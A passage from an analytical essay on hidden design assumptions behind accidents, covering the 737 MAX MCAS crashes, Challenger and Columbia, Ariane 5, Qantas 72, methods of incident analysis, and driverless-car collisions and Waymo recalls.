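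KNKT found two more omissions in the tests. The tests covered stabiliser movements of only up to 0.6 degrees, although the final version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at low speed. They also left out repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed these and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would trim the aircraft each time. Testing repeated activations would have been a good way to check that assumption.

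On flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, well inside Boeing's limit. But he used the electric trim only after MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, and at the second activation he took eight seconds to use it. Each use of the trim also reset MCAS, which could push the nose down again five seconds later. Near the end he handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75. The stabiliser also kept stopping, unlike in an ordinary runaway, and the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel.

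Feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator would have produced the alarms together. Such a test was feasible, since investigators later recreated the accident flight in Boeing's engineering simulator. *The Jakarta Post* reported that KNKT told victims' families Boeing's assumptions had been "consistent with current industry guidelines" (*Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, 2019).

 

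The weakness therefore extended beyond one aircraft, and the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It first asked the FAA to make Boeing consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming how pilots would respond, and then to extend this requirement to all other airliners with US certification. It also called for proper methods of validating such assumptions and for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. The NTSB noted that a 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

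### What pilots and regulators knew

In March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences between the MAX and earlier 737s. It reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background and that existing procedures would deal with any malfunction. The FAA agreed. According to KNKT, Boeing and the FAA did not discuss a failure like the one on flight 610. Boeing was relying on pilots to handle malfunctions of a function they had not been told about.

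In the same month, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds, raising the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations could now move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and updated one description of the system, but did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. According to the NTSB, pilots later re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and did not change its classification. This is hard to reconcile with KNKT's finding about the 0.6-degree tests, unless the new evaluation also did not reach 2.5 degrees.

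Lion Air's 737 MAX aircraft also lacked a warning that was part of the approved design, the AOA DISAGREE message, which was meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. The installed software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the error before the MAX entered service. Boeing discovered it soon afterwards, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for the next software update. Pilots who had trained on older 737s could reasonably have taken the absence of the message to mean that the sensors agreed.

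Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false reading and instruct pilots to switch off the stabiliser's motor. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight recorder data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, when MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time. These details come from a preliminary report, but they suggest that telling pilots about the problem was not enough to make the original assumption true.

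### The crew who coped

The Lion Air aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stick shaker ran throughout that flight, and MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit had pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The crew then trimmed by hand and flew on to Jakarta.

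In the technical log, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light about pressure in the control system. He did not mention the runaway stabiliser or the stick shaker, which he thought was a result of the airspeed problem. After landing, the switches went back to their normal position, which removed another clue. An engineer followed the procedure for the altitude warning, cleaned out the pressure lines and released the aircraft. KNKT found that neither of the procedures for the logged airspeed and altitude warnings required a check of the angle-of-attack readings, although the procedure for the missing AOA DISAGREE message did.

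The captain also filed a safety report, but it described only disagreements in the speed and altitude readings. The duty manager took it for an everyday fault. The safety department was not due to process it until office hours the next day, and Flight 610 took off that morning.

The crew saved the aircraft by coping with the problem, but this also made the event look less serious in the written record. The captain of flight 610 may also have made a problem harder to see by coping with it. He kept the aircraft under control for several minutes by trimming repeatedly, then handed it over without mentioning how much trimming it needed. KNKT could not determine why. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, he may have been too busy to explain, or he may have expected his colleague to notice.

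One aircraft is too small a sample to establish how often skilled people hide a fault in this way. But crews had also under-reported this aircraft's earlier problems with speed and altitude readings. The log contained two occurrences, while the flight recorder captured three.

Boeing had records of 27 events between 2001 and 2018 in which a 737's stick shaker activated during or shortly after take-off. Eighteen crews turned back, three diverted, five continued and the outcome of one is unknown. KNKT argues that such events should have led Boeing to foresee sensor failures. The events may have seemed reassuring because crews usually landed safely. However, most of this period was before the MAX, and a false reading on an older 737 could not trigger MCAS.

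### Near misses read as successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers judge a near miss as a success and feel safer, even if the calculated risk has not changed.

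In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students ran a simulated vehicle day by day and could look up information such as estimates of damage to its wheels. The researchers paid the students according to their results. All the students saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, so the researchers could attribute a difference in risk-taking to that paragraph.

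Later work supports the predicted effect. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which concluded that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, asked participants how they would respond to a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier near miss without harmful consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read nothing or had read about a near miss with conspicuous harm. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk.

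Some reassurance after a near miss is reasonable, because survival is evidence of safety, but that evidence is usually weak. Suppose a fault causes disaster on either one flight in 10 or one in 100, and an analyst thinks these equally likely. The average risk is 5.5 percent. One safe flight with the fault lowers it to 5.3 percent, and ten lower it to 3.5 percent. Now suppose the first safe flight came back with visible damage, and that such damage appears on half of safe flights if the fault is the more dangerous kind, but on one in 20 if it is the milder kind. The risk then rises to 9.1 percent. Whether a near miss should reassure anyone therefore depends on how close it came to disaster, and the Denpasar crew did not record that in their log.

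Students in a simulation and people imagining a hurricane may behave differently from professional operators, but there is some evidence from real organisations. Design World reports on a study of anomalies during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the project's significance. This is a correlation, and leaders may have stressed safety when staff were already more alert, but it suggests that the bias is not fixed. Tinsley likewise attributes some failures to learn from near misses to bad leadership and others to basic psychology.

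### How a deviation becomes normal

Near misses over several years can change what an organisation counts as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets.

Hot gas had damaged O-rings on shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. As Vaughan explains in Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*, engineers ran tests when the damage first appeared and thought they understood the problem. The next launch went well, but the damage returned a few launches later. A second ring had always stopped the gas from escaping, so NASA waived its own requirements for the seals and kept flying while engineers worked on the problem without much urgency.

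In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three kinds of signal that made it seem reasonable to keep flying the shuttle despite damage. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some were weak, because damage outside the accepted range had occurred in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Others became routine, and engineers took the repeated damage as a sign that the shuttle was performing as predicted. She finds the same pattern before the loss of Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had come loose on many earlier flights before a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle.

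NASA stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but was less willing to delay its schedule for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Its pre-launch reviews could not easily correct this, because senior officials depended on information and analysis from the same engineering groups that had already accepted the damage. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that an organisation's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody is concealing it.

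The official investigation of Columbia reached similar conclusions, but it is not fully independent support because Vaughan worked on its staff and the investigators used her research on Challenger. Anomalies also occurred on every shuttle mission, so a researcher would need to know how many NASA accepted without harm to measure the danger of accepting them.

Normalisation explains less about Dhahran, because the attack came only two weeks after the Israeli data. The closest parallel in the 737 MAX case is Boeing's decision to leave the missing AOA DISAGREE message unfixed until the next update. But that was a single decision, whereas Vaughan describes a standard that slips a little each time nothing goes wrong.

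### Did the operators already know?

A simpler explanation for many accidents is that the people closest to the system knew about the danger and nobody listened. This explanation fits Turner's unheeded warnings and part of the Challenger story. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers warned about the low temperature before the launch but lacked enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and the foam, and that managers' power stifled engineers' input. But she argues that the engineers had also judged the damage safe on earlier flights, a mistaken conclusion they shared for years despite knowing the facts.

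If operators knew and were ignored, there should be a message from before the accident that names both the condition and the danger. At Dhahran, the closest example is the Israeli data, which the Project Office acted on within five days. Communication failed later, when the office sent users a warning that gave no number. For the 737 MAX, the Denpasar captain reported some symptoms but could not have named MCAS, because his manual did not mention it. It was Boeing's own engineers and test pilots who had discussed repeated activations.

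| Explanation | Patriot at Dhahran | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Tests shared the designers' assumptions | Plausible, but the evidence is indirect | Strong support |
| The system gave no useful signal | Strong support | Partial: there were many alarms, but none identified the sensor |
| Skilled people compensated | No direct evidence | Strong support from the Denpasar flight |
| People read a near miss as a success | Little support | Partial: the airline treated the Denpasar flight as routine |
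| Deviations became normal | Little support | Weak support |
| Knowledge was divided | Strong support | Strong support |
| Use or design changed after the original analysis | Strong support: new targets and longer running | Strong support: MCAS gained more power before approval |
| Operators knew and were ignored | Little support | Little support |

Where operators know of a danger, an organisation needs to protect people who report it and make sure that somebody with authority answers them. These measures would have done little for the crew at Dhahran, who needed a data recorder or a restart interval stated in hours, or for the pilots of flight 610, who needed to know that MCAS existed and what the previous crew had done to stop it.

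## What an incident analysis can show about an assumption

After an accident, investigators can usually establish much of what happened from recordings and wreckage. Hidden assumptions are harder to recover because nobody wrote them down, so investigators have to infer them from people's decisions. They can easily get this wrong, since anyone who knows the outcome can think of something that somebody should have doubted.

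### From events to an assumption

An investigator can work from the events to the assumption in five steps:

1. Reconstruct the sequence of events, keeping recorded facts apart from interpretation.
2. Find a decision that contributed to the accident but was correct under the model its makers were using, which Hall and Silva write as W′.
3. Ask what had to be true of the world for that decision to be safe. The answer is a candidate assumption.
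4. Search documents from before the accident to see whether anyone had recorded the assumption or tested it.
5. Check whether it was false on the day, and whether the accident would still have happened if it had been true.

Busby, Hughes and colleagues (2003), in *How Distribution in Human Problem Solving Imperils Systems*, reasoned similarly about accidents on offshore oil and gas installations. In one case, a crane crew's radio channel failed without anyone noticing, and the operator missed three "stop" messages. Carrying on was safe only if silence meant nobody had anything to say, so the researchers inferred the assumption "No signals means all is well".

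The third step is the least certain because the same decision can be safe under different assumptions. The crane operator may have believed that the radio could not fail, that he would notice if it did, or that a colleague would wave. An incident report may not contain enough information to determine which assumption was made.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, swerved off course about 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, then broke up and exploded. The official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), is unusually clear about the decisions behind the loss.

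The rocket had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby. Their software was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. It included an alignment function, which works out which way the instruments are pointing while the rocket stands still on the pad. The function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results no longer meant anything. The failure then unfolded as follows:

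1. The alignment function treated the rocket's movement as instrument error. One of its results, called horizontal bias, grew with the rocket's horizontal speed.
2. The program converted this result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. At 36.7 seconds the number was too large and the conversion failed.
3. The standby unit's computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later.
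4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off its boosters. This triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

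Programmers could have protected the conversion so that an oversized number did not stop the computer. They found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's load within 80 percent of its capacity, reasoning that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

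Several of the project's partners had agreed to this decision, but the inquiry found no justification for it in the source code and concluded that the volume of project documents had obscured the assumption behind it from outside reviewers. An assumption can therefore be hidden from the people who need to check it even if others have discussed and accepted it.

The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the measuring units, although a comparison would have shown that the safety margin was gone. The supplier tested the units rigorously for environmental conditions but never simulated the movements of an Ariane 5 flight. Lions describes how it could have done this on the ground, with a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and artificial acceleration signals fed into the units. The inquiry concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

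Engineers had a second chance in their simulations of the whole flight. They originally planned to connect the real units but decided in 1992 to use software models of them, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and partly because the simulator couldn't produce precise enough signals. The inquiry accepted these reasons as technically valid but objected that a system test should also check whether a unit suits its new use, even if that makes the test less precise.

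The alignment function ran after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. If a countdown stopped in the last few seconds, earlier Ariane rockets could resume it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. Launch crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the developers kept it for commonality. The inquiry supposed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. This is normally a good rule, and Downer gives similar caution much of the credit for the reliability of airliners, but Ariane 5 flew differently from the rockets the software was written for.

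The rule that shut down both computers also assumed that an error in the program came from a random hardware fault. An identical backup helps when a component breaks, but not when the fault is a design error, such as the one behind the UK's flight-plan failure of 2023. The inquiry found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate whatever happens, and that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives.

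The technical part of this explanation is about as certain as such findings can be. Searchers recovered both units, investigators read the data stored in them, and a simulation with the real trajectory reproduced the failure. The evidence for why people made their decisions is weaker, especially for the decision to keep the alignment function.

### Two methods and their results

Investigators also use formal methods to organise such findings. Ladkin and his colleagues developed *Why-Because Analysis*, in which the analyst draws a graph of events and conditions and links two of them only if the second would not have occurred without the first. The analyst also checks that the causes shown for each event are together enough to produce it. For Ariane 501, the graph would link the shutdowns to the oversized number, the unprotected conversion and the shutdown rule. It would link the oversized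 number to the trajectory and the running alignment function.

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst works out who was responsible for keeping the system within safe limits, what instructions they gave, what information they got back and what they believed. An analyst applying STAMP to Ariane 501 would note that the supplier met its specification, then ask why the partners left the trajectory out of that specification and why no review compared the trajectory with the software's limits. Leveson's STPA method applies the same model to systems that have not yet failed.

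The two methods can give different but compatible answers about the same accident. A Why-Because graph may stop at "the conversion was unprotected", which is true and necessary to the accident but omits the belief that made leaving it unprotected seem safe. A STAMP-based analysis is more likely to find that belief, but may list a dozen management weaknesses without establishing that correcting any one of them would have saved the rocket. Why-Because analysis is therefore stronger on the last of the five steps, and STAMP is stronger on finding the decision and the reasoning behind it.

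### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The nose dropped again, less violently, under three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces both drops to false readings of the angle of attack.

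The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, each reporting through its own data unit. Flight computers usually guard against a bad sensor by using the middle one of three readings. On the A330 this could go wrong, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and could both be misled in the same way when the aircraft flew slightly sideways. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with a filter that worked like this:

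- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle reading, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a sensor's reading stayed wrong for more than a second, the computers rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average of the two current readings without comparing it with the third sensor.

A single short spike did no harm, but if a spike ended within a second and another was present 1.2 seconds after the first began, the computers treated the second as genuine. Simulations matched the first drop when sensor 1 produced a spike of 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 correctly read 2.3 degrees. The average was about 26 degrees, so the computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down. The captain pulled back on his control stick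 immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

Airbus had introduced this filter to solve another problem. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. The engineers redesigned the filter and limited the use of a stored value to 1.2 seconds, because an older value could be badly out of date during a manoeuvre.

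The safety assessment included a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, the outcome that later injured people. It identified only one way for bad sensor data to cause this, the simultaneous failure of two data units, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes and steady drift from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight. The data unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways the unit could fail.

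Airbus had therefore assumed that the filter could cope with any fault in a single data unit. The ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this in the specification or the safety assessment, which makes it a hidden assumption. But the ATSB thought a formal statement would not necessarily have prompted another test, because the engineers had already considered every kind of faulty data they knew of.

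The ATSB thought a systematic examination could probably have found the fault if it had covered all types of input in each of the filter's modes, and especially at the changes between modes. This would be hard for a whole flight-control system but more reasonable for a small change to a critical function. The computers checked the sensors 25 times a second. Testing pairs of spikes of a fixed height, each lasting up to one second, with the second spike starting up to two seconds after the first, would have meant 25 × 25 × 50, or 31,250, combinations. At four seconds per combination, the tests would have taken about 35 hours on a simulator running in real time. However, somebody would first have had to think of testing repeated spikes from one unit.

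The investigators never discovered what made the data unit fail. They found that it had probably been labelling the value of one measurement as another, and they judged most possible triggers unlikely, including a software bug and radio transmissions from a nearby naval station. They could not tell whether a high-energy particle triggered the failure. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion about the filter, which would have responded the same way whatever caused the spikes.

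### Studies of many incidents

Busby and colleagues analysed 59 incident reports from a UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) database and reports on four major offshore accidents. For each case, they drew a simple causal network, identified how people had relied on one another or on the equipment, and inferred the assumption behind that reliance. They identified about 30 types of assumption in three groups: that the technical system was reasonably designed, that the organisation's arrangements suited the task, and that the people involved knew what they needed to know.

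The most common assumption was that others had left a system complete. In one case, a team disconnected an instrument line for maintenance and nobody reconnected it before start-up. In another, workers had to clear an area before using radiography equipment. The two precautions, sending somebody to look and making a loudspeaker announcement, both failed, probably because the people responsible for each assumed that the other was more effective.

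The researchers wanted a list of prompts for designers and maintenance staff, not proof of what had caused each incident. They argued that an inference could be useful for this purpose if it might be true. That standard is sensible for a checklist, but it means their counts are of plausible assumptions, not established causes. They also warned that the list might be incomplete and that the number of cases of each type did not measure the losses that type caused.

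HSE's *Out of control* (2003) concerns failures of industrial control systems. It keeps the analysis from its first edition, published in 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, HSE classified 34 incidents by primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
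| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44 percent is 15 of the 34 incidents. HSE's aim was to raise awareness with instructive cases, and even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 61 percent. Categorising an incident also takes judgement. Ariane 501 could count as a specification error because of the missing trajectory, or as a design error because of the shutdown rule. The ATSB considered calling Qantas 72 a case of incomplete requirements but decided it was more useful to treat it as a weakness in the safety assessment.

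Robyn Lutz avoided part of the selection problem in a 1993 study of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She examined 387 software errors that engineers had found during testing, so her sample did not depend on an accident. The errors that affected safety came mainly from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft actually needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

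Her results and HSE's both suggest that many dangerous errors are made before anyone writes the code. This supports the emphasis on W, the description of the world. But an inadequate specification need not contain a false assumption, because an engineer may have left out a function or written an ambiguous sentence.

### Hindsight and the choice of accident model

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving participants an account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Participants who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 percent. Participants told that one of the other outcomes had occurred also rated that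 outcome as more likely. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still overestimated its probability.

Once an investigator knows that two spikes 1.2 seconds apart can defeat a filter, the gap in the design looks obvious. ATSB was careful not to judge an earlier event with this hindsight. In September 2006 the same data unit on the same aircraft had sent out spikes for about half an hour, causing false warnings but no reported change in the flight path. The crew switched the unit off, and mechanics tested it and found nothing wrong. ATSB acknowledged that an investigation could in theory have revealed the problem, but concluded that there were good reasons not to start one, given the information available in 2006.

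The findings also depend on the investigator's idea of what an accident is. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that such ideas influence the data investigators collect and the causes they identify. Most investigators describe a chain of events and largely choose where it starts. If they are looking for someone to blame, they tend to stop tracing the chain back when they find a suitable person.

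Leveson discusses the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. A pilot meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the navigation computer, as the chart suggested. The computer used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot's plan led to the wrong entry, including the pilots' failure to check the new course, the mismatch between chart and computer, poor feedback from the display, inadequate training and the lack of an international standard. Each is consistent with the facts, and each suggests a different assumption, such as that pilots always check a new course or that a code means the same thing on paper and on screen.

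Leveson recommends identifying all seven factors. Doing so can help prevent another crash because each suggests a different improvement, but it doesn't establish how much each contributed. Her own model has a similar bias. An analyst who regards accidents as failures of control will probably find inadequate control somewhere, because any organisation could have supervised something more closely.

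### Telling an explanation from an invention

A false assumption can be named after any accident by taking what happened and saying that people assumed it wouldn't. "Engineers assumed the rocket would not explode" is true but explains nothing. A proposed assumption is more likely to be a real explanation if it meets these conditions:

- It is specific enough that somebody could have checked it before the accident.
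- Someone relied on it, as shown by a document or by a feature of the design that would make little sense otherwise.
- Evidence other than the accident itself shows that it was false.
- A simulation, calculation or experiment indicates that the accident would not have happened if it had been true.
- It leads to discoveries elsewhere, such as the same weakness in another system.

The table applies the first four conditions to assumptions that might be proposed for Ariane 501 and Qantas 72.

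| Proposed assumption | Did someone rely on it? | Was it false, and did that matter? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane's horizontal bias will fit into 16 bits | Yes, in leaving the conversion unprotected | Yes; the units' memories and a simulation agree | A strong explanation |
| A software error means a broken component | Yes, in the rule that shut down the computers | Yes; both units were healthy | A strong explanation of why the backup was useless |
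| Ariane's software is correct | Yes, in general | Yes, but any software failure would make it false | Too vague to guide a test |
| The A330's filter can handle any fault in one data unit | Yes, according to Airbus | Yes | Real, but broad |
| One data unit will not send spikes 1.2 seconds apart | Only in effect; there is no sign that anyone considered it | Yes; simulations reproduce the nose drop | Explains the accident, but describes a gap in people's thinking |
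| Seated passengers wear their seat belts | No sign that the filter's designers did | At least 60 did not, which made the injuries worse | Explains some of the harm but not the drop |

The first two entries for the A330 are a broad belief and a narrow consequence of it. The engineers held the broad belief, but it was too general to show them what to test, and nobody had thought of the narrow statement that would have done so. An investigator who reports only the narrow statement makes the engineers seem careless about a specific danger that they had failed to imagine. Downer's concept of epistemic accidents depends on this difference, because a belief can be reasonable even if one of its consequences is false.

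Airbus's later work satisfies the fifth condition. Its engineers reviewed how the A330's computers filtered other measurements and found several for which the computers could also mishandle repeated spikes, though only when one of the three data units was already unavailable. Their explanation of Qantas 72 led them to these weaknesses, which had not yet caused an accident.

Sometimes the evidence needed for these checks is lost. After NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December 1999, investigators concluded that its software had probably mistaken a jolt from the legs opening for contact with the ground and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. They had no descent data to confirm this, so the explanation was less certain than the one for Ariane, though it was specific and worth acting on.

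### What incidents cannot show on their own

A collection of incidents can show how often an assumption appears when something has gone wrong, but judging how dangerous the assumption is also requires knowing how often people make it when nothing goes wrong.

Suppose an assumption appears in 30 of 60 incidents. If workers also make it in half of all ordinary jobs, jobs with the assumption are no riskier than jobs without it. If they make it in only 10 percent of ordinary jobs, those jobs are about nine times as risky as the rest. If they make it in 90 percent, jobs with the assumption are only about a ninth as risky, perhaps because it is a useful habit that occasionally fails. The incident reports would look identical in all three cases. Busby and colleagues therefore can't say which of their 30 types is the most dangerous. Likewise, HSE's 44 percent doesn't show that a system with a poor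 specification is more likely to fail than one that engineers have modified.

The Qantas 72 investigation had better information because the ATSB obtained records of total operating hours. The data units had produced this kind of fault three times in 128 million hours. Airbus A330s and the closely related A340s had flown 28 million hours with one such accident, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The ATSB noted that this rate was within the range that certification guidance allowed for a hazardous event, which goes up to 10 per 100 million hours.

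However, a single event is weak evidence about a rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million, so the true rate could have been twice the limit. Airbus's own target was stricter, at less than one in a billion hours. If the fleet had met that target, the chance of at least one such accident in 28 million hours would have been under 3 percent.

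Hours of use are informative only if the system met the relevant condition during them. Ariane 4's successful launches did not test how the software would handle a large horizontal bias, because the rocket's trajectory kept that value small. The half hour of spikes in 2006 did test the A330's filter, and the filter passed. In 2008 it failed twice within five minutes of the first spike, presumably because the spikes happened to be timed in a way it could not handle.

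Better records of ordinary faults would help investigators make such comparisons. ATSB found that airlines' databases usually recorded the aircraft and the type of equipment involved in a fault, but not the individual unit. Manufacturers generally heard about a fault only if the airline removed the unit and sent it back, so neither airlines nor manufacturers could easily track a unit that malfunctioned once every few years and was moved to another aircraft in between. ATSB recognised that better records would not have prevented the accident, because the unit's earlier faults were neither frequent nor unusual enough to justify an investigation.

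## Conditions found after launch in driverless cars

The aviation industry loses track of some faults because different companies fly the aircraft, build them and make their parts. A driverless-taxi company can avoid this because it usually owns all its cars, keeps recordings of their trips and can update all their software within weeks. In the United States, it must also report safety defects to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The filing, called a *recall report*, describes the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. The remedy is usually new software, so a recalled car may never need to go to a garage.

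Recall reports are a good source on conditions that designers missed or handled badly. But a condition that a company found in simulation and fixed before launch never leads to a recall, so the reports can't show what share of conditions went unfixed.

### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternately labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

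Uber's automated driving system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the human operator to brake. She had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and replayed the recorded sensor data through it. In that simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before impact.

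On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but only if nobody is under the car. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

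### Eight Waymo recalls

The table lists eight of the recalls made by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from February 2024 to November 2026. Waymo describes what its cars did, but in the reports for the first six recalls it leaves the cause blank or marks it "not reported". The assumptions in the second column are therefore inferred from the defect and the remedy. The one about school buses is the best supported, because Waymo explained how that defect worked.

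| Condition | Assumption (inferred) | How it came to light | Remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed backwards at an angle (24E-013) | A towed vehicle follows the one towing it | Two cars hit the same pickup | Software | None in the later recalls |
| Pole standing in the roadway (24E-049) | Poles stand behind a road edge that is on the map | One collision | Software and maps | None in the later recalls |
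| Gates and chains (25E-034) | The car will detect a barrier and respond in time | Waymo's internal reviews, then an NHTSA inquiry | Software | 16 known collisions over two years |
| Stopped school bus (25E084) | A car that seems to be in a bus's way should move | Field monitoring; news reports prompted NHTSA's inquiry | Software | Yes, after the fix |
| Flooded fast road (26E026) | Slowing down is a sufficient response to flood water | One car slowed but went on | Narrower ODD, with a final remedy to follow | None in the recall report |
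| Freeway construction zone (26E035) | The car will recognise a closure, and avoiding other hazards will not lead it into one | 13 entries | Software, route planning and remote help | Yes, in the autumn |
| Closed freeway lane (26E086) | The June remedy covers other lane closures | 11 incidents | Freeway driving suspended, no final fix | Repeats the outcome in the row above |
| Officer directing traffic (November 2026) | An instruction lapses when the officer is out of sight | One collision | Software | Too early to tell |

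### Objects in unusual places

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (NHTSA, 2024) describes two collisions with the same towed pickup. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

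Two Waymo cars encountered the same tow truck minutes apart. Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare", which is probably true. But every car had the same software, so one rare object could cause the same failure in each car that encountered it. The rule of three requires independent trials, and these two encounters were not independent.

The collision with the pole, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), required four conditions at once:

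1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could use.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

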